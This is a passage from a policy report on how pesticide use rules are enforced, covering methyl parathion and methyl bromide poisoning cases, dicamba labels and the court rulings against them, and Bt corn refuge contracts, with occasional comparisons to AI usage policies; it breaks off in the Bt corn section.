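Other people got the chemical without any contact with a dealer. Robert Bell sold about 62 gallons of it to residents of a low-income apartment complex in Alexandria, Louisiana. Eighty of the roughly 96 apartments tested positive, according to EPA's *Mississippi Man Pleads Guilty to Illegal Pesticide Use* (1998). In New Orleans, officials found farm pesticides in whiskey and Coke bottles. Minnie Lou Rudd, 73, died after drinking pesticide that someone had sold her in a milk jug without the label and its warnings. She had mistaken the jug for groceries.

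#### How it came to light

Complaints uncovered the spraying, as they do with pesticide drift. Late in 1994 an Ohio homeowner told the state about a chemical smell that had lasted for weeks after an exterminator's visit. Investigators traced it to Lutellis Kilgore, a handyman who had brought methyl parathion back from Louisiana. EPA officials then disagreed about whether Ohio was an isolated case. The agency's Chicago office sent undercover investigators to a street market, where they searched for weeks and found no methyl parathion.

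Two years later Denise Wainwright, a customer of Walls, heard that members of a church he had sprayed were ill, and she complained to a newspaper reporter and then to the state. Since Walls had begun spraying her trailer in 1991, she had been seeing doctors for what seemed to be a permanent flu, and for mouth sores after he sprayed her dentures. Her doctors told her she was allergic to the dentures. Few of the other victims connected their headaches and rashes with the spraying, and many liked the helpful men who had got rid of their roaches.

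Many residents suffered nausea, vomiting and diarrhea. By October 1997 officials had looked into as many as six deaths but had not formally linked any to the spraying. Gloria Oliver, of Chicago, had convulsions after a sprayer treated her home and died in March 1996 after nearly two months on a respirator. A county doctor said such symptoms could come from an acute reaction to the pesticide, but was cautious about blaming it. The body breaks methyl parathion down so quickly that an autopsy is not much help.

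#### Cleanup, prison terms and new packaging

EPA and the states moved about 4,000 people out while crews decontaminated their homes. EPA cleaned 232 homes in Ohio for more than $20 million, according to *Illegal Use of Methyl Parathion Insecticide*, an alert from the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry. Over the following year EPA spent $69 million on more than 700 homes and businesses, nearly $100,000 each.

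Walls received six and a half years in prison, at that time the longest term a federal judge had given for environmental crimes. Kilgore got 37 months after admitting he had sprayed more than 60 properties, according to EPA's *Ohio Man Sentenced in Pesticide Case* (1997). Total sentences can exceed FIFRA's one-year maximum because prosecutors can charge multiple offenses. The indictment of a father and son in Memphis had 42 counts, each punishable by up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. It alleged that the father had bought at least 280 gallons in Mississippi between 1992 and 1996, according to EPA's *Two Tennessee Men Arrested on Pesticide Charges* (1998).

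The changes that followed dealt mostly with the product and its sale. In December 1996 EPA and the manufacturers signed an agreement covering the liquid concentrate the sprayers had used. The manufacturers recalled unopened containers and agreed to sell the concentrate only in barcoded, returnable, tamper-resistant containers that need special equipment to open, which would make it much harder to pour some into a bottle. Retailers had to record the buyer's name, the product's number and the date, and report them to the manufacturers, whose reports EPA could see. Purchases that a buyer spread over many stores would now be recorded in one place. These records covered only the sale, whereas a company that hosts an AI model can keep monitoring a verified user.

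The manufacturers also agreed to add a strong odor as a warning. This was probably the weakest of the changes, because the product already smelled of rotten eggs and the customers had not minded. One of them said the smell was how you knew it was working.

Mississippi also tightened its licensing. EPA expected the agreement to make diversion "much more difficult and unlikely", but gave no later count of illegal sales to test that forecast. In 1999 EPA also ended the use of methyl parathion on certain fruits and vegetables, mainly because of residues in children's food.

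### Methyl bromide at a resort on St. John

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, warehouses and cargo. It has no smell and does not irritate the skin or eyes, so people can breathe a toxic dose without noticing. EPA banned its use inside homes in 1984.

In March 2015 a family of four from Delaware was on vacation at the Sirenusa condominium resort on St. John, in the US Virgin Islands. On March 18 two employees of the pest-control company Terminix treated the empty unit below them for powderpost beetles, which eat wood. They used a method known as "tape and seal", in which workers closed off the treated area with plastic sheeting and tape, released a gas and told customers to stay out for two or three days. The gas seeped upstairs into the family's unit.

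The labels on Terminix's three methyl bromide products limited the gas to treating commodities for quarantine or before shipment, plus a few other uses, none of them in homes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. The Terminix International Company Limited Partnership* (2017). The company's branch manager in the islands had taken the required training and held a valid certificate, which authorized him to buy the gas.

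The manager, Jose Rivera, also knew the rule. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Terminix Branch Manager Sentenced for Illegally Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide* (2019) notes that his training taught him to read and follow the entire label. The label was far easier to follow than 40 pages of instructions about wind and buffers, since here it only required him not to use the gas in a home.

#### How doctors found the cause

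The family reached a hospital on March 20 with muscle jerks, weakness and trouble finding words. *Severe Illness from Methyl Bromide Exposure at a Condominium Resort* (Kulkarni, Duncan and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors first suspected another class of pesticide, or poisoning from reef fish. But other people who had eaten the same food were well. Someone then called the resort's management and learned about the fumigation, which had taken place two days earlier.

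Three of the four needed a ventilator. At the end of June, three were still in inpatient rehabilitation, and the two teenage sons suffered permanent neurological damage, according to CBS News (2016). On March 24, six days after the treatment, the air in the family's unit still contained 1.12 parts per million of methyl bromide, above EPA's level of concern of 0.33 for a full day's exposure.

Investigators identified 37 other people who might have breathed the gas at the resort and managed to question 16 of them. Six had symptoms such as headache, and four of the six were emergency responders who had come without knowing about the gas.

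Prosecutors also charged Terminix with treating 17 other units or buildings in the islands earlier, between September 2012 and February 2015, including a community center and four units at the same resort. Of the people questioned, none who had been exposed only to the resort's October 2014 treatment reported falling ill. The company would probably have continued these treatments if the upstairs unit had been empty in March.

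#### Penalties, and money for training

In a 2016 plea agreement, Terminix and its Virgin Islands subsidiary accepted a $10 million package of fines, restitution and community service. According to a later Justice Department account, the final sentence in November 2017 included $4.6 million in fines for each company and $1.2 million to EPA for cleanup. Insurance Journal (2017) reported a lower total of $8 million in fines at the time and said that the family had received "full restitution". Either total was at least twice what Scotts Miracle-Gro had paid in 2012. Rivera received a 12-month prison sentence.

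Terminix stopped using methyl bromide in the United States and its territories, except under one government contract at the Port of Baltimore. EPA sent warnings to applicators in the region, and later to regulators in every state. While on probation, the companies also had to show EPA the changes they made to their internal management, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TERMINIX Companies Agree to Pay $10 Million for Applying Restricted-Use Pesticide*. The plea agreement set aside another $1 million, mainly to train pesticide applicators in the Virgin Islands. Training may help the workers whom managers like Rivera send out, but it is an odd remedy for a manager who was already trained. Oversight by the parent company, or by someone comparing the branch's gas purchases with its lawful jobs, would have been more likely to catch him.

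The investigation spread to Puerto Rico, where EPA found hundreds of illegal uses of methyl bromide in buildings, including a school and a nursing home. One fumigator without the required training had used it in homes 41 times.

### What the Inspector General found about home fumigation

EPA's internal auditors then looked at lawful home fumigation. Fumigators who treat whole houses for termites mostly use another restricted gas, sulfuryl fluoride. They cover the house with a tent, release the gas, leave it for 18 to 24 hours, then air the building and test it before anyone goes back in. Fumigators do nearly 200,000 of these treatments a year in Florida and California.

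The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Measures Can Be Taken to Prevent Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016) reports at least 11 deaths and two serious injuries in those two states since 2002. Only one death followed a violation by the applicators, who had not cleared everyone out of the building. Two were suicides. The other eight people had entered unsecured tents. The label required door locks, warning signs and an irritating gas to drive people out, but it did not require anyone to secure the tents against entry.

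EPA objected to the draft, arguing that break-ins, trespass and suicide accounted for most of the deaths and that neither new labels nor better training would stop people who were determined to get in. The auditors replied that the label had a gap regardless of people's motives for entering. Training applicators does little about strangers who enter a tent, but a fence or a guard might stop some of them. EPA agreed to look into both measures.

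The second serious injury resulted from the applicators' own failures. In August 2015 a family of five went back into their home in Palm City, Florida, after a fumigator had cleared it. The company's meters were defective, uncalibrated and not adapted to the current safety limit of one part per million. Its operators had also skipped the manufacturer's training program, which the label required.

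The auditors found that hardly anyone was enforcing the training requirement. Operators were supposed to complete the program before buying or using the gas, but untrained operators were buying it. None of the four state agencies the auditors contacted, in California, Florida, Georgia and Hawaii, had a way to check whether operators had been trained. Officials in California and Georgia thought this was the dealer's job. EPA's enforcement office confirmed that skipping the training violated federal law.

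The label also called for an "approved" device to test the air, but EPA's pesticide staff told the auditors that they did not approve such devices and did not know who did. An earlier review found that a meter in use since the 1980s had drifted by as much as 80 percent after about 28 days, so EPA required calibration within a month before use. Staff knew of no similar review since 2004, when the agency cut the limit from five parts per million to one.

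Puerto Rico's agriculture department could not tell the auditors how many homes fumigators treated each year, how much sulfuryl fluoride they bought or how many inspections it had made. Fumigators there did not have to give notice of a job. California, Florida and Georgia do require notice, and officials in all three regarded the chance of an inspection as a strong deterrent. This is their judgment rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because an inspector who knows the address and the day can watch the work.

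EPA accepted six of the seven recommendations and promised new guidance on barriers, training and meters by the end of 2018. It also said it would consider requiring everyone on a fumigation crew to be certified, instead of letting uncertified workers work under supervision.

### Does certification make people comply?

There is little evidence on how often trained applicators break the label compared with untrained ones. The audits and court files describe what went wrong, but neither they nor the 2012 inspection totals compare the two groups.

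At about 200,000 fumigations a year, California and Florida together would have had roughly 2.8 million between 2002 and 2015. The auditors tied one death and one family's poisoning to the applicators' own mistakes. That is a good safety record for a gas this toxic, even allowing for the years of Florida files that the auditors did not review. But certification is only one possible reason, because the door locks, the warning gas and the air tests would protect people too. The count also leaves out milder injuries and violations that hurt nobody.

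Certification is most likely to help where the danger comes from ignorance. An applicator who learns why a meter needs calibrating has a reason to calibrate it. But an exam cannot show whether an applicant intends to follow the label. Rivera was not ignorant, and if the investigators were right, neither were most of the cockroach sprayers.

The state can also take away a license. Five days after the family on St. John reached the hospital, the Virgin Islands government ordered Terminix to stop using methyl bromide anywhere in the territory. The company was easy to find and had a business to protect, and it also stopped using the gas almost everywhere else.

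Lee Poole, who sprayed homes around Houma, Louisiana, was not certified, so there was no certificate to revoke. The state took enforcement action against him twice for improper and unlicensed use of methyl parathion, but he sprayed more homes with it in February 1996. According to EPA's *Former Louisiana Resident Sentenced for Illegal Methyl Parathion Application* (1998), a federal court sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to repay $2,189,000 for the cleanup.

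## Dicamba, 2016 to 2026: a label that careful users could not follow

Farmers who spray dicamba have a much harder label to follow than Terminix's branch manager, who only had to keep methyl bromide out of homes. Dicamba moves easily onto other people's land, and since 2016 EPA has approved it four times for spraying over soybeans and cotton engineered to survive it. Each approval brought new rules for the person spraying. By late 2018 the label was forty pages long, and applicators and farm businesses were telling EPA that even people who tried could not always follow it. Federal courts struck down the 2018 approval in 2020 and the 2020 approval in 2024. Opponents have also sued over the February 2026 approval.

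### How dicamba leaves the field

Dicamba mimics auxin, a plant hormone, and makes a plant's cells grow abnormally until the plant dies. Corn and wheat tolerate it naturally, but it can injure or kill ordinary soybeans, grapes, potatoes, fruit trees, oaks and many other broadleaf plants. The characteristic sign of injury is a leaf that curls into a cup.

Dicamba can reach a neighbor's land in several ways, as Fletcher (2020) explained for the Ninth Circuit appeals court in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. Wind can carry droplets during spraying. A temperature inversion can hold a concentrated cloud near the ground until a light breeze moves it. Dicamba that has already landed on leaves or soil can turn to vapor hours or days later, especially in hot weather. It sometimes travels a mile or more.

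The amount of vapor depends heavily on the acidity of the spray mixture. In test data that EPA reviewed for its 2026 decision, more acidic mixtures consistently gave off more dicamba (EPA memorandum, filed in court by the American Soybean Association, 2026). Manufacturers sell dicamba as a salt, and in an acidic mixture some of it turns into dicamba acid, which evaporates more readily. Additives that keep the mixture from becoming acidic reduce the vapor but do not eliminate it.

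Suppose a farmer sprays dicamba at ten in the morning with the right nozzles at the right height, in a 6-mile-an-hour wind that blows away from his neighbor's soybeans. Two days later the temperature reaches 93 degrees, the wind turns, and dicamba rises from his field and settles on her soybeans. He obeyed every rule about wind, but those rules could not have protected her crop from dicamba that evaporated after he sprayed.

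For decades this mattered less, because farmers mostly used dicamba in late winter or early spring, before planting, when the weather was cooler and there was less growing nearby to injure. Then many weeds became resistant to glyphosate, the main ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. One of them is Palmer amaranth, which can take over a field. Monsanto patented genes that let soybeans and cotton survive dicamba, so that farmers could spray "over the top" of the growing crop. This moved the spraying into the summer, when the neighbors' soybeans are in leaf. Between 2012 and 2016, farmers put an average of 537,000 pounds of dicamba a year on soybeans. In 2017 they sprayed almost 8 million pounds on soybeans that had already come up.

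### Three labels in two years

Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, began selling the tolerant seed for the 2016 season, before EPA had approved any dicamba product to spray over the growing crop. Farmers planted about 1.7 million acres of the soybeans, and some reportedly sprayed older dicamba products on them illegally.

Late in 2016, EPA approved new, less volatile dicamba products for two years. It relied partly on Monsanto's own tests on two small fields, 3.4 acres in Georgia and 9.6 acres in Texas. At the time, the company was not letting independent scientists test the product. The label banned spraying in wind above 15 miles an hour, during temperature inversions, and when rain was forecast within 24 hours. It also required a 110-foot buffer on the downwind side of the field. EPA wrote that it expected these rules to "eliminate any offsite exposures".

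In 2017 farmers planted dicamba-tolerant seed on 27 million acres. By the end of the season, states were investigating 2,708 complaints of dicamba damage. University weed scientists estimated that the chemical had injured about 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 24 states, or 4 percent of the national crop. An EPA chart of drift complaints in 16 states shows just under 1,000 a year from 2013 to 2015, nearly 1,250 in 2016, more than 3,000 in 2017, and a little over 2,250 in 2018. The chart covers all weedkillers, so it doesn't show dicamba's exact share, but Fletcher found that EPA had no other explanation for the spike. Most damage goes unreported, so the true figures were higher.

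EPA tightened the label for 2018, accepting changes that Monsanto had proposed. Applicators could now spray only between sunrise and sunset, in wind between 3 and 10 miles an hour. They needed special training and had to be certified or work under someone who was. In the eight states that plant the most soybeans, dicamba complaints fell only from 1,287 to 1,064.

EPA nevertheless extended the approvals for two more years on October 31, 2018, with a third version of the label. The new label shortened the permitted spraying day by three hours, barred spraying over soybeans more than 45 days after planting, and allowed only certified applicators to spray. EPA's Inspector General later found that political considerations had influenced the decision to extend. EPA (2021) acknowledged that senior managers had changed career scientists' conclusions without documenting their reasons.

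### Forty-seven lawful hours

By the time EPA made that decision, it had received a good deal of evidence about whether people could follow the label. Brian Major, a grain farmer in Kentucky, wrote to the agency in August 2018 about a field of tolerant soybeans surrounded by sensitive crops. The label banned spraying when the wind was below 3 miles an hour or blowing toward a sensitive crop. On that field, any wind strong enough to be legal would blow toward one, so Major concluded that "there is no legal way to spray this field".

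Two Purdue University specialists, Bill Johnson and Joe Ikley, used June 2018 weather from a site near one of the university's Indiana farms to count the hours in which wind and inversions would have allowed spraying. They found 47 in the whole month. One day had 11 hours and another had 8. The other 28 hours were scattered over eight days, in stretches of one to six hours, and on the remaining 20 days nobody could have sprayed lawfully.

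This count was generous. Johnson and Ikley checked when rain actually fell, but the label also banned spraying when rain was in the forecast. They also left out the rule on wind direction, which Major had been unable to follow. Still, a farmer with 600 acres and a sprayer that covers 50 acres an hour, to take round numbers, needs 12 hours for one pass, and could have done it in June if he was ready on the right two days. A company that sprays for dozens of farmers could not have served them all in 47 hours. An executive at HeartLand Co-op in Iowa said his sales manager had counted only 44 lawful hours for the company's sprayers under the 2017 label.

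The best evidence that users could follow the label comes from applicators. In July and August 2018 the Illinois Fertilizer and Chemical Association asked its members whether their operators had been able to follow the dicamba label effectively that year. About 66 percent answered yes, 28 percent said most of the time, and 6 percent said no. But the respondents were professionals with training and good equipment, and they had reason not to admit breaking federal law. Even so, about a third did not answer with an unqualified yes, and one commented that an on-label application was impossible "as the label is written".

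### What the 2020 ruling required of EPA

FIFRA required EPA to weigh the costs of the new use against its benefits. EPA's estimate of the costs depended on the label's restrictions, which reduce drift only to the extent that people follow them. A label that would prevent 90 percent of the damage if everyone followed it prevents only 54 percent if 60 percent of the spraying complies and the rest does as much harm as before. An agency that counts the full 90 percent underestimates the cost.

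EPA's 2018 decision did not mention the evidence that users had trouble following the earlier labels, or the chance that a stricter label would make the trouble worse. The Ninth Circuit held in June 2020 that this omission was a serious error. The record showed that the earlier restrictions were "difficult if not impossible to follow for even conscientious users", so EPA could not approve the product by assuming that people would comply with an even stricter label.

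The judges found five other errors. EPA had used a Monsanto forecast of 40 million acres of tolerant soybeans, although the record pointed to as many as 50 million. It had treated under-reporting of damage as an open question and declined to estimate the damage. It had ignored the pressure on farmers to buy tolerant seed in self-defense, and the quarrels that dicamba had caused between neighbors. The court struck down the approvals because of all six errors together, so it is unclear whether the evidence on compliance would have been enough by itself. The judges required EPA to account for likely violations before deciding whether the benefits are worth it, but did not forbid it to approve a label that is hard to follow.

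No one has to make that calculation for an AI usage policy, because no US agency approves its text. A developer that writes a rule its customers can't realistically follow will probably learn this only from the violations it detects.

The ruling came on June 3, in the middle of the growing season, after farmers had bought the seed and the spray. EPA and Monsanto had asked the court to leave the approvals in force while the agency corrected its reasoning. The judges refused, although they acknowledged that growers were in this position "through no fault of their own". Five days later EPA canceled the products but let farmers use up what they had bought.

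### The 2020 label, and a second defeat

EPA approved over-the-top dicamba again in October 2020, this time for five years. The new label required a 240-foot downwind buffer and an additive in every tank to limit vapor, and it banned spraying over soybeans after June 30. These measures dealt with vapor more directly than the earlier rules about wind.

The new restrictions made little difference. EPA received about 3,500 reports of dicamba damage for the 2021 season. The reports covered more than a million acres of soybeans without the tolerance gene and a 160,000-acre wildlife refuge. EPA concluded that the number, severity and geographic spread of the incidents had hardly changed from before the restrictions. The 2021 soybean acreage is not comparable to the 3.6 million acres that scientists estimated for 2017, because it comes from incident reports.

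The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona then struck down the 2020 approvals as well, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), because EPA had not announced the applications and taken public comments. FIFRA requires both for a new use of a pesticide. EPA argued that the use was not new because one over-the-top product, Tavium, was still registered. The court rejected this argument. EPA had registered Tavium in 2019 as substantially the same as the products whose approvals the Ninth Circuit later threw out, so Tavium could not be a basis for approving them again. The mistake was procedural, but it kept the neighbors who bore the damage from commenting, and the Ninth Circuit had already faulted EPA for overlooking harm to people like them. No approval was in force for the 2024 and 2025 seasons.

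In its 2020 decision, EPA also announced that states could no longer use FIFRA's special local needs provision to add their own limits on dicamba, as they had been doing. After the bad 2021 season, states that wanted stricter federal labels had to wait for the manufacturers to request them. The manufacturers requested them for Iowa and Minnesota in 2022, and for Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and South Dakota in 2023.

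### Indiana's June 20 cut-off

Indiana could act under its own law without waiting. Its pesticide board can classify a weedkiller as "highly volatile", after which using it requires written permission from the state chemist. The board put over-the-top dicamba in this class and, starting with the 2020 season, set June 20 as the last day to spray it. Scott (2022) reported each year's drift complaints to the board in *2021 Drift Data Review & Dicamba Update*. The last column is the total minus the dicamba cases.

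| Year | All drift complaints | Dicamba | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| 2017 | 233 | 134 | 99 |
| 2018 | 231 | 158 | 73 |
| 2019 | 344 | 197 | 147 |
| 2020 | 231 | 83 | 148 |
| 2021 | 195 | 66 | 129 |

Dicamba complaints fell by 58 percent in the first year of the cut-off and by two-thirds over two years. The drop looks larger because 2019 was an unusually bad year, but complaints in 2021 were still well under half the 2017 to 2019 average of 163.

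The drop in dicamba complaints could have had other causes. Farmers may have grown tired of complaining, as many in Missouri had, or the pandemic may have discouraged them. In either case, complaints about other weedkillers should have dropped too, but they went from 147 to 148. Farmers could also have lost faith in dicamba investigations in particular, since vapor is so hard to trace, but it would be odd for that to happen suddenly in the year the rule changed.

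Defensive planting may also explain the drop in complaints, because neighbors who switch to tolerant soybeans no longer risk losing that crop to dicamba. But farmers had been switching since 2017 while complaints kept rising, so this explanation fits a gradual decline better than a sudden one.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling probably reduced spraying in June 2020, which makes that year's drop in Indiana's complaints harder to interpret. But the products were back on the market in 2021, and Indiana's complaints fell further. The new federal label does not easily explain the 2021 drop either, because according to Scott most states' complaints stayed the same or got worse that year. Weather is the hardest explanation to rule out with only two seasons of data.

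Other states' experience also supports the cut-off. For the 2018 season, Minnesota banned spraying after June 20 and on earlier days above 85 degrees, and its complaints fell from 250 to 29. Illinois added no restrictions to the federal label that year, and its complaints rose from 245 to 330. Arkansas banned over-the-top spraying from mid-April through October, and its complaints fell from 986 to 200. In its 2026 memorandum, in the American Soybean Association filing, EPA puts the decline at 50 to 70 percent in the three states for which it had data on earlier cut-off dates, but cautions that weather, under-reporting and other factors could have contributed.

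An early cut-off helps in two ways, though these figures don't show how much each contributes. It keeps dicamba off the fields in the hottest part of the season, when more of it evaporates, and it is easy to obey and to check. A farmer can tell whether June 20 has passed without a weather station, and an investigator needs to establish only the day he sprayed. The timing matters as much as the simplicity, since the federal cut-off of June 30 was just as simple and only ten days later, but did not noticeably reduce damage nationally in 2021.

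A cutoff date also stops harmless spraying. A farmer who planted late after a wet spring is not allowed to spray on June 25, even if his weeds are ready for treatment, the day is cool with a steady breeze, and no sensitive crop is nearby. An AI provider makes a similar tradeoff when it blocks a whole category of requests because it cannot tell good purposes from bad ones.

### Who blamed what

Monsanto maintained that its product was rarely at fault. It received 1,002 calls about damage by July 19, 2017, and 468 by the same date in 2018. After evaluating 450 of the 2018 calls, it reported only eight incidents that vapor might have caused, none of them confirmed. It suspected older dicamba sprayed on nearby corn, and thought that publicity had led farmers to notice injuries that had been there for years. Fletcher was not persuaded, because farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades with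 few complaints, and by 2012 they were using it on only about 12 percent of corn acres, down from between 21 and 29 percent in the mid-1990s.

Doubts about the incident data came mainly from Monsanto. In its 2018 decision, EPA wrote that "others" believed people were over-reporting damage, but it cited only Monsanto in the footnote. The state officials and university agronomists in the record thought people were under-reporting it. EPA is now more cautious about the data, and notes in its 2026 memorandum that some reports are anecdotal and that many incidents are never reported, sometimes because of pressure from people who want to keep the product.

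The memorandum also lists possible violations by applicators: spraying after the cut-off date or upwind of sensitive crops, leaving out the required additive, and using cheaper dicamba products that EPA had not approved for the purpose. In many cases investigators could not find the source, and EPA could not say how much of the damage came from violations and how much from vapor after lawful spraying. Enforcement could reduce only the damage from violations. Ford Baldwin, a weed consultant in Arkansas, thought dicamba had "a chemistry problem that likely cannot be fixed" by better application.

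Growers who want dicamba have a serious weed problem too. Palmer amaranth can grow three inches a day, and in some fields the main alternatives, 2,4-D and glufosinate, no longer kill it. The Ninth Circuit accepted that dicamba helps farmers control such weeds and slows resistance to other chemicals. But in 2018 EPA declined to find that dicamba protected yields better than other programs, and by 2026 some weeds had become resistant to it as well. EPA now rates dicamba's benefit to farmers with those weeds as low.

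Some neighbors' losses were personal. Mike Hayes, who owns a resort in Tennessee, gave up on the garden that supplied its restaurant after dicamba wiped it out three times in one year. An Illinois woman who withheld her name for fear of reprisals described damage to hundred-year-old oaks that she and her husband would not live to see replaced. She said the farmers she complained to had not apologized. Bader Farms, a Missouri peach grower, sued over its losses.

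Farmers also bought tolerant seed just to protect their crops from drift. Sonny Beck, head of a seed company that sold more than a million bags of it in 2018, urged EPA to allow dicamba only before planting. He worried that fear of drift would keep other seed technologies from getting a chance. His testimony carries some weight because the rule would probably have reduced his company's sales.

### The 2026 label

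In February 2026 EPA approved three products again, Bayer's Stryax, BASF's Engenia and Syngenta's Tavium, until February 6, 2028. EPA (2026) described the restrictions as the strongest in its history for this use. The new label halves the total amount of dicamba that a farmer may put on an acre in a year, to one pound, and doubles the required dose of the additive that limits vapor. As Jenkins (2026), in *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again*, reported, it also drops the cut-off dates. The main rules have changed like this:

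| Rule | 2017 | 2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021 label | 2026 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, miles an hour | 15 or less | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Time of day | No set hours | Sunrise to sunset | One hour after sunrise to two hours before sunset | Same | Same |
| Basic downwind buffer | 110 feet | 110 feet | 110 feet | 240 feet | 240 feet |
| Last date for soybeans | None | None | 45 days after planting | June 30 | None |
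| Temperature limit | None | None | None | None | 95 degrees, with a partial limit from 85 |

The applicator must go by the National Weather Service's forecast highs for that day and the next, rather than by a date. If both are below 85 degrees, he may spray all his fields. If either is 95 or higher, he may not spray. Otherwise, he may treat at most half of the dicamba-tolerant acres that the grower manages in that county, and must leave the rest until the third day.

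He must also measure the temperature in the field when he starts and at every refill, and the higher of the reading and the forecast counts. Say a farmer has 600 acres of tolerant soybeans in one county and a forecast of 84 degrees for both days. He has sprayed 350 acres when his thermometer shows 86. He has to stop at once, because he has already sprayed more than half of his acres. If he had sprayed only 200 acres by then, he could have continued up to 300.

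This rule is aimed at vapor, and the scientific case for it is good, since heat drives dicamba off the leaves. It is considerably harder to enforce than the June 20 cutoff. An investigator who arrives weeks later has to know the forecast that morning, the readings in the field, how many tolerant acres the grower had in the county, and how many he had treated by what time. The weather service can supply the forecast. Most of the rest depends on the farmer's own records, and in May 2025 the Department of Agriculture rescinded the federal rule that had required certified applicators to keep them. The dicamba label now calls for whatever records federal and state law still require, so the records may be less complete in some states than in others.

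EPA resolved this trade-off differently for different rules. It had proposed to replace the limits on the time of day with a ban on spraying during inversions, but restored them after commenters said that set hours were easier to follow and enforce. On calendar dates, EPA made the opposite choice. In its memorandum in the American Soybean Association filing, it argues that a calendar date can stop farmers from spraying when the risk of vapor is low, and that it affects regions unequally because hot weather comes earlier in the South. A single national date would fit Texas and Minnesota badly, but separate state dates would avoid that problem, and EPA agreed to allow them if the manufacturers ask. Applicators must check a website for state rules within the week before they spray. By July 2026, some areas had stricter dates or temperature limits than the federal label (Martin, 2026, *Dicamba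 Rules Bring Hope and Concern*).

EPA concedes that the temperature rules and additives make this label more complicated than a typical weedkiller label, but it expects users to find it simpler than the earlier dicamba labels. The three companies now use the same layout, and applicators no longer have to look up approved nozzles online. Still, there was confusion from the start. EPA announced that the label bans spraying within 48 hours of forecast rain, and the National Agricultural Law Center repeated this in its summary. But EPA had dropped that rule, according to its decision memorandum. The label bans spraying during rain and on saturated soil, and only advises against spraying when rain is likely before the product dries.

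### The 2026 season and the new lawsuits

A brief search found no state or national count of dicamba complaints for 2026, but that doesn't mean there were few. Bayer is not required to send EPA its first tally of damage reports until January 15, 2027. In July, *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (Bauer, 2026) reported that the herbicide remained controversial and that the new rules might not stop the drift.

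The lawsuits began on February 20, two weeks after the approval, when the National Family Farm Coalition (2026) and three environmental and food-safety groups asked the Ninth Circuit to set the approval aside. The coalition and its allies, who had won in 2020 and 2024, objected that the new approval was "in many ways more permissive" than the old ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmental Groups Sue EPA for Greenlighting Dicamba Herbicide* (2026). Bayer told the farm news service DTN that it stood behind EPA's review (Jenkins, 2026, *Groups Sue EPA Over New Dicamba Labels*). A farmer quoted in the same article expected the decision to "pit farmer against farmer" and drive some out of food production.

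Four days later the growers sued too. In a petition to the Eighth Circuit, the American Soybean Association called some of the new label's restrictions arbitrary and capricious. The association had earlier welcomed the label, and the chairman of the National Cotton Council had said that his members supported requirements that are "workable in the field", according to Cotton Grower's *EPA Announces Reapproval of Dicamba Products*.

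The Ninth Circuit's initial schedule gave the environmental groups until May 11 to file their opening brief and EPA until June 10 to respond, with extensions possible. The National Agricultural Law Center points out that the approval could expire before the court rules. Something similar happened with the challenge to the 2016 approval. The judges heard arguments in August 2018, EPA replaced the approval in October, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the first label was lawful.

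## Insect-resistant corn: a use rule enforced by the seller's contract

State inspectors enforce the dicamba label, but for insect-resistant corn EPA left most of the enforcement to the companies that sell the seed. Farmers who grow this corn must also plant some ordinary corn nearby. They agree to this in a contract with the seed company, which must check on its customers and stop selling to repeat violators. This is probably as close as pesticide regulation comes to an AI company enforcing its own usage policy. By 2008, about a quarter of the farmers said they were breaking the rule. From 2003 to 2007, the companies reported stopping sales to three growers.

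### Why farmers must plant corn that insects can eat

Bt corn is named after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium that makes proteins toxic to certain insects. Seed companies put the genes for these proteins into corn, so a caterpillar or rootworm that eats the plant dies. EPA regulates the proteins as pesticides under FIFRA. They do not harm mammals, and they have replaced much insecticide spraying. Insecticide use fell from 0.21 pounds per acre of corn just before Bt corn arrived to 0.02 pounds in 2010, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016).

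Bt corn makes its poison all season, in nearly every part of the plant. The few insects that survive on it are likely to be resistant, and they pass the resistance to their young. EPA therefore requires a refuge, an area of non-Bt corn where ordinary insects can live and breed.

Suppose ten resistant moths emerge from a Bt field. With no refuge nearby, they can mate only with each other, and all their young can survive on Bt corn. If 990 ordinary moths come from a refuge, each resistant moth has about a 1% chance of mating with another resistant one, so nearly all the resistant moths' young inherit a single copy of the resistance gene. Those young die on Bt corn if the gene is recessive but survive if it is dominant, in which case the refuge does much less good.

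The size of the refuge depends on the risk of resistance. For corn with one toxin against caterpillars, the refuge must be 20 percent of the farmer's corn in the Corn Belt and 50 percent in cotton-growing regions, according to EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*. The southern figure is higher because the corn earworm feeds on both corn and cotton, and both crops may contain Bt proteins. Corn with two or more toxins against the same pest needs a refuge of 5 percent in the Corn Belt and 20 percent in the cotton regions. A separate refuge must be close enough to the Bt corn for insects from the two areas to meet, usually within half a mile.

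Each farmer pays for his own refuge, but the benefit is shared by everyone whose insects interbreed with his. In an area with 100 farms of equal size, suppose each refuge costs its farmer $4,000 a year in lost yield and extra work and, by slowing resistance, is worth $20,000 a year to the whole area. If everyone plants one, each farmer gains $20,000 at a cost of $4,000. But a farmer who skips his own refuge saves $4,000 and loses only $200, his one-hundredth share of its benefit.

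Planting a refuge may cost farmers less than they think. *Bt Corn and Refuge* (Alsdorf, 2025) reports that many southern growers skip the refuge because they worry that non-Bt corn will yield less. Yet in North Carolina trials in 2022 and 2023, matched pairs of Bt and non-Bt varieties yielded the same, and the non-Bt seed usually costs less. A farmer still has to find a good non-Bt variety and stop to change seed during a busy planting season.

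### How the contract works

EPA has no direct authority over how an individual grower plants a refuge, according to its Inspector General. But it can attach conditions to a company's registration. EPA's *Terms and Conditions for Bt Corn Registrations* (2010) set out what the seed company Syngenta had to do to keep selling one type of Bt corn until 2015.

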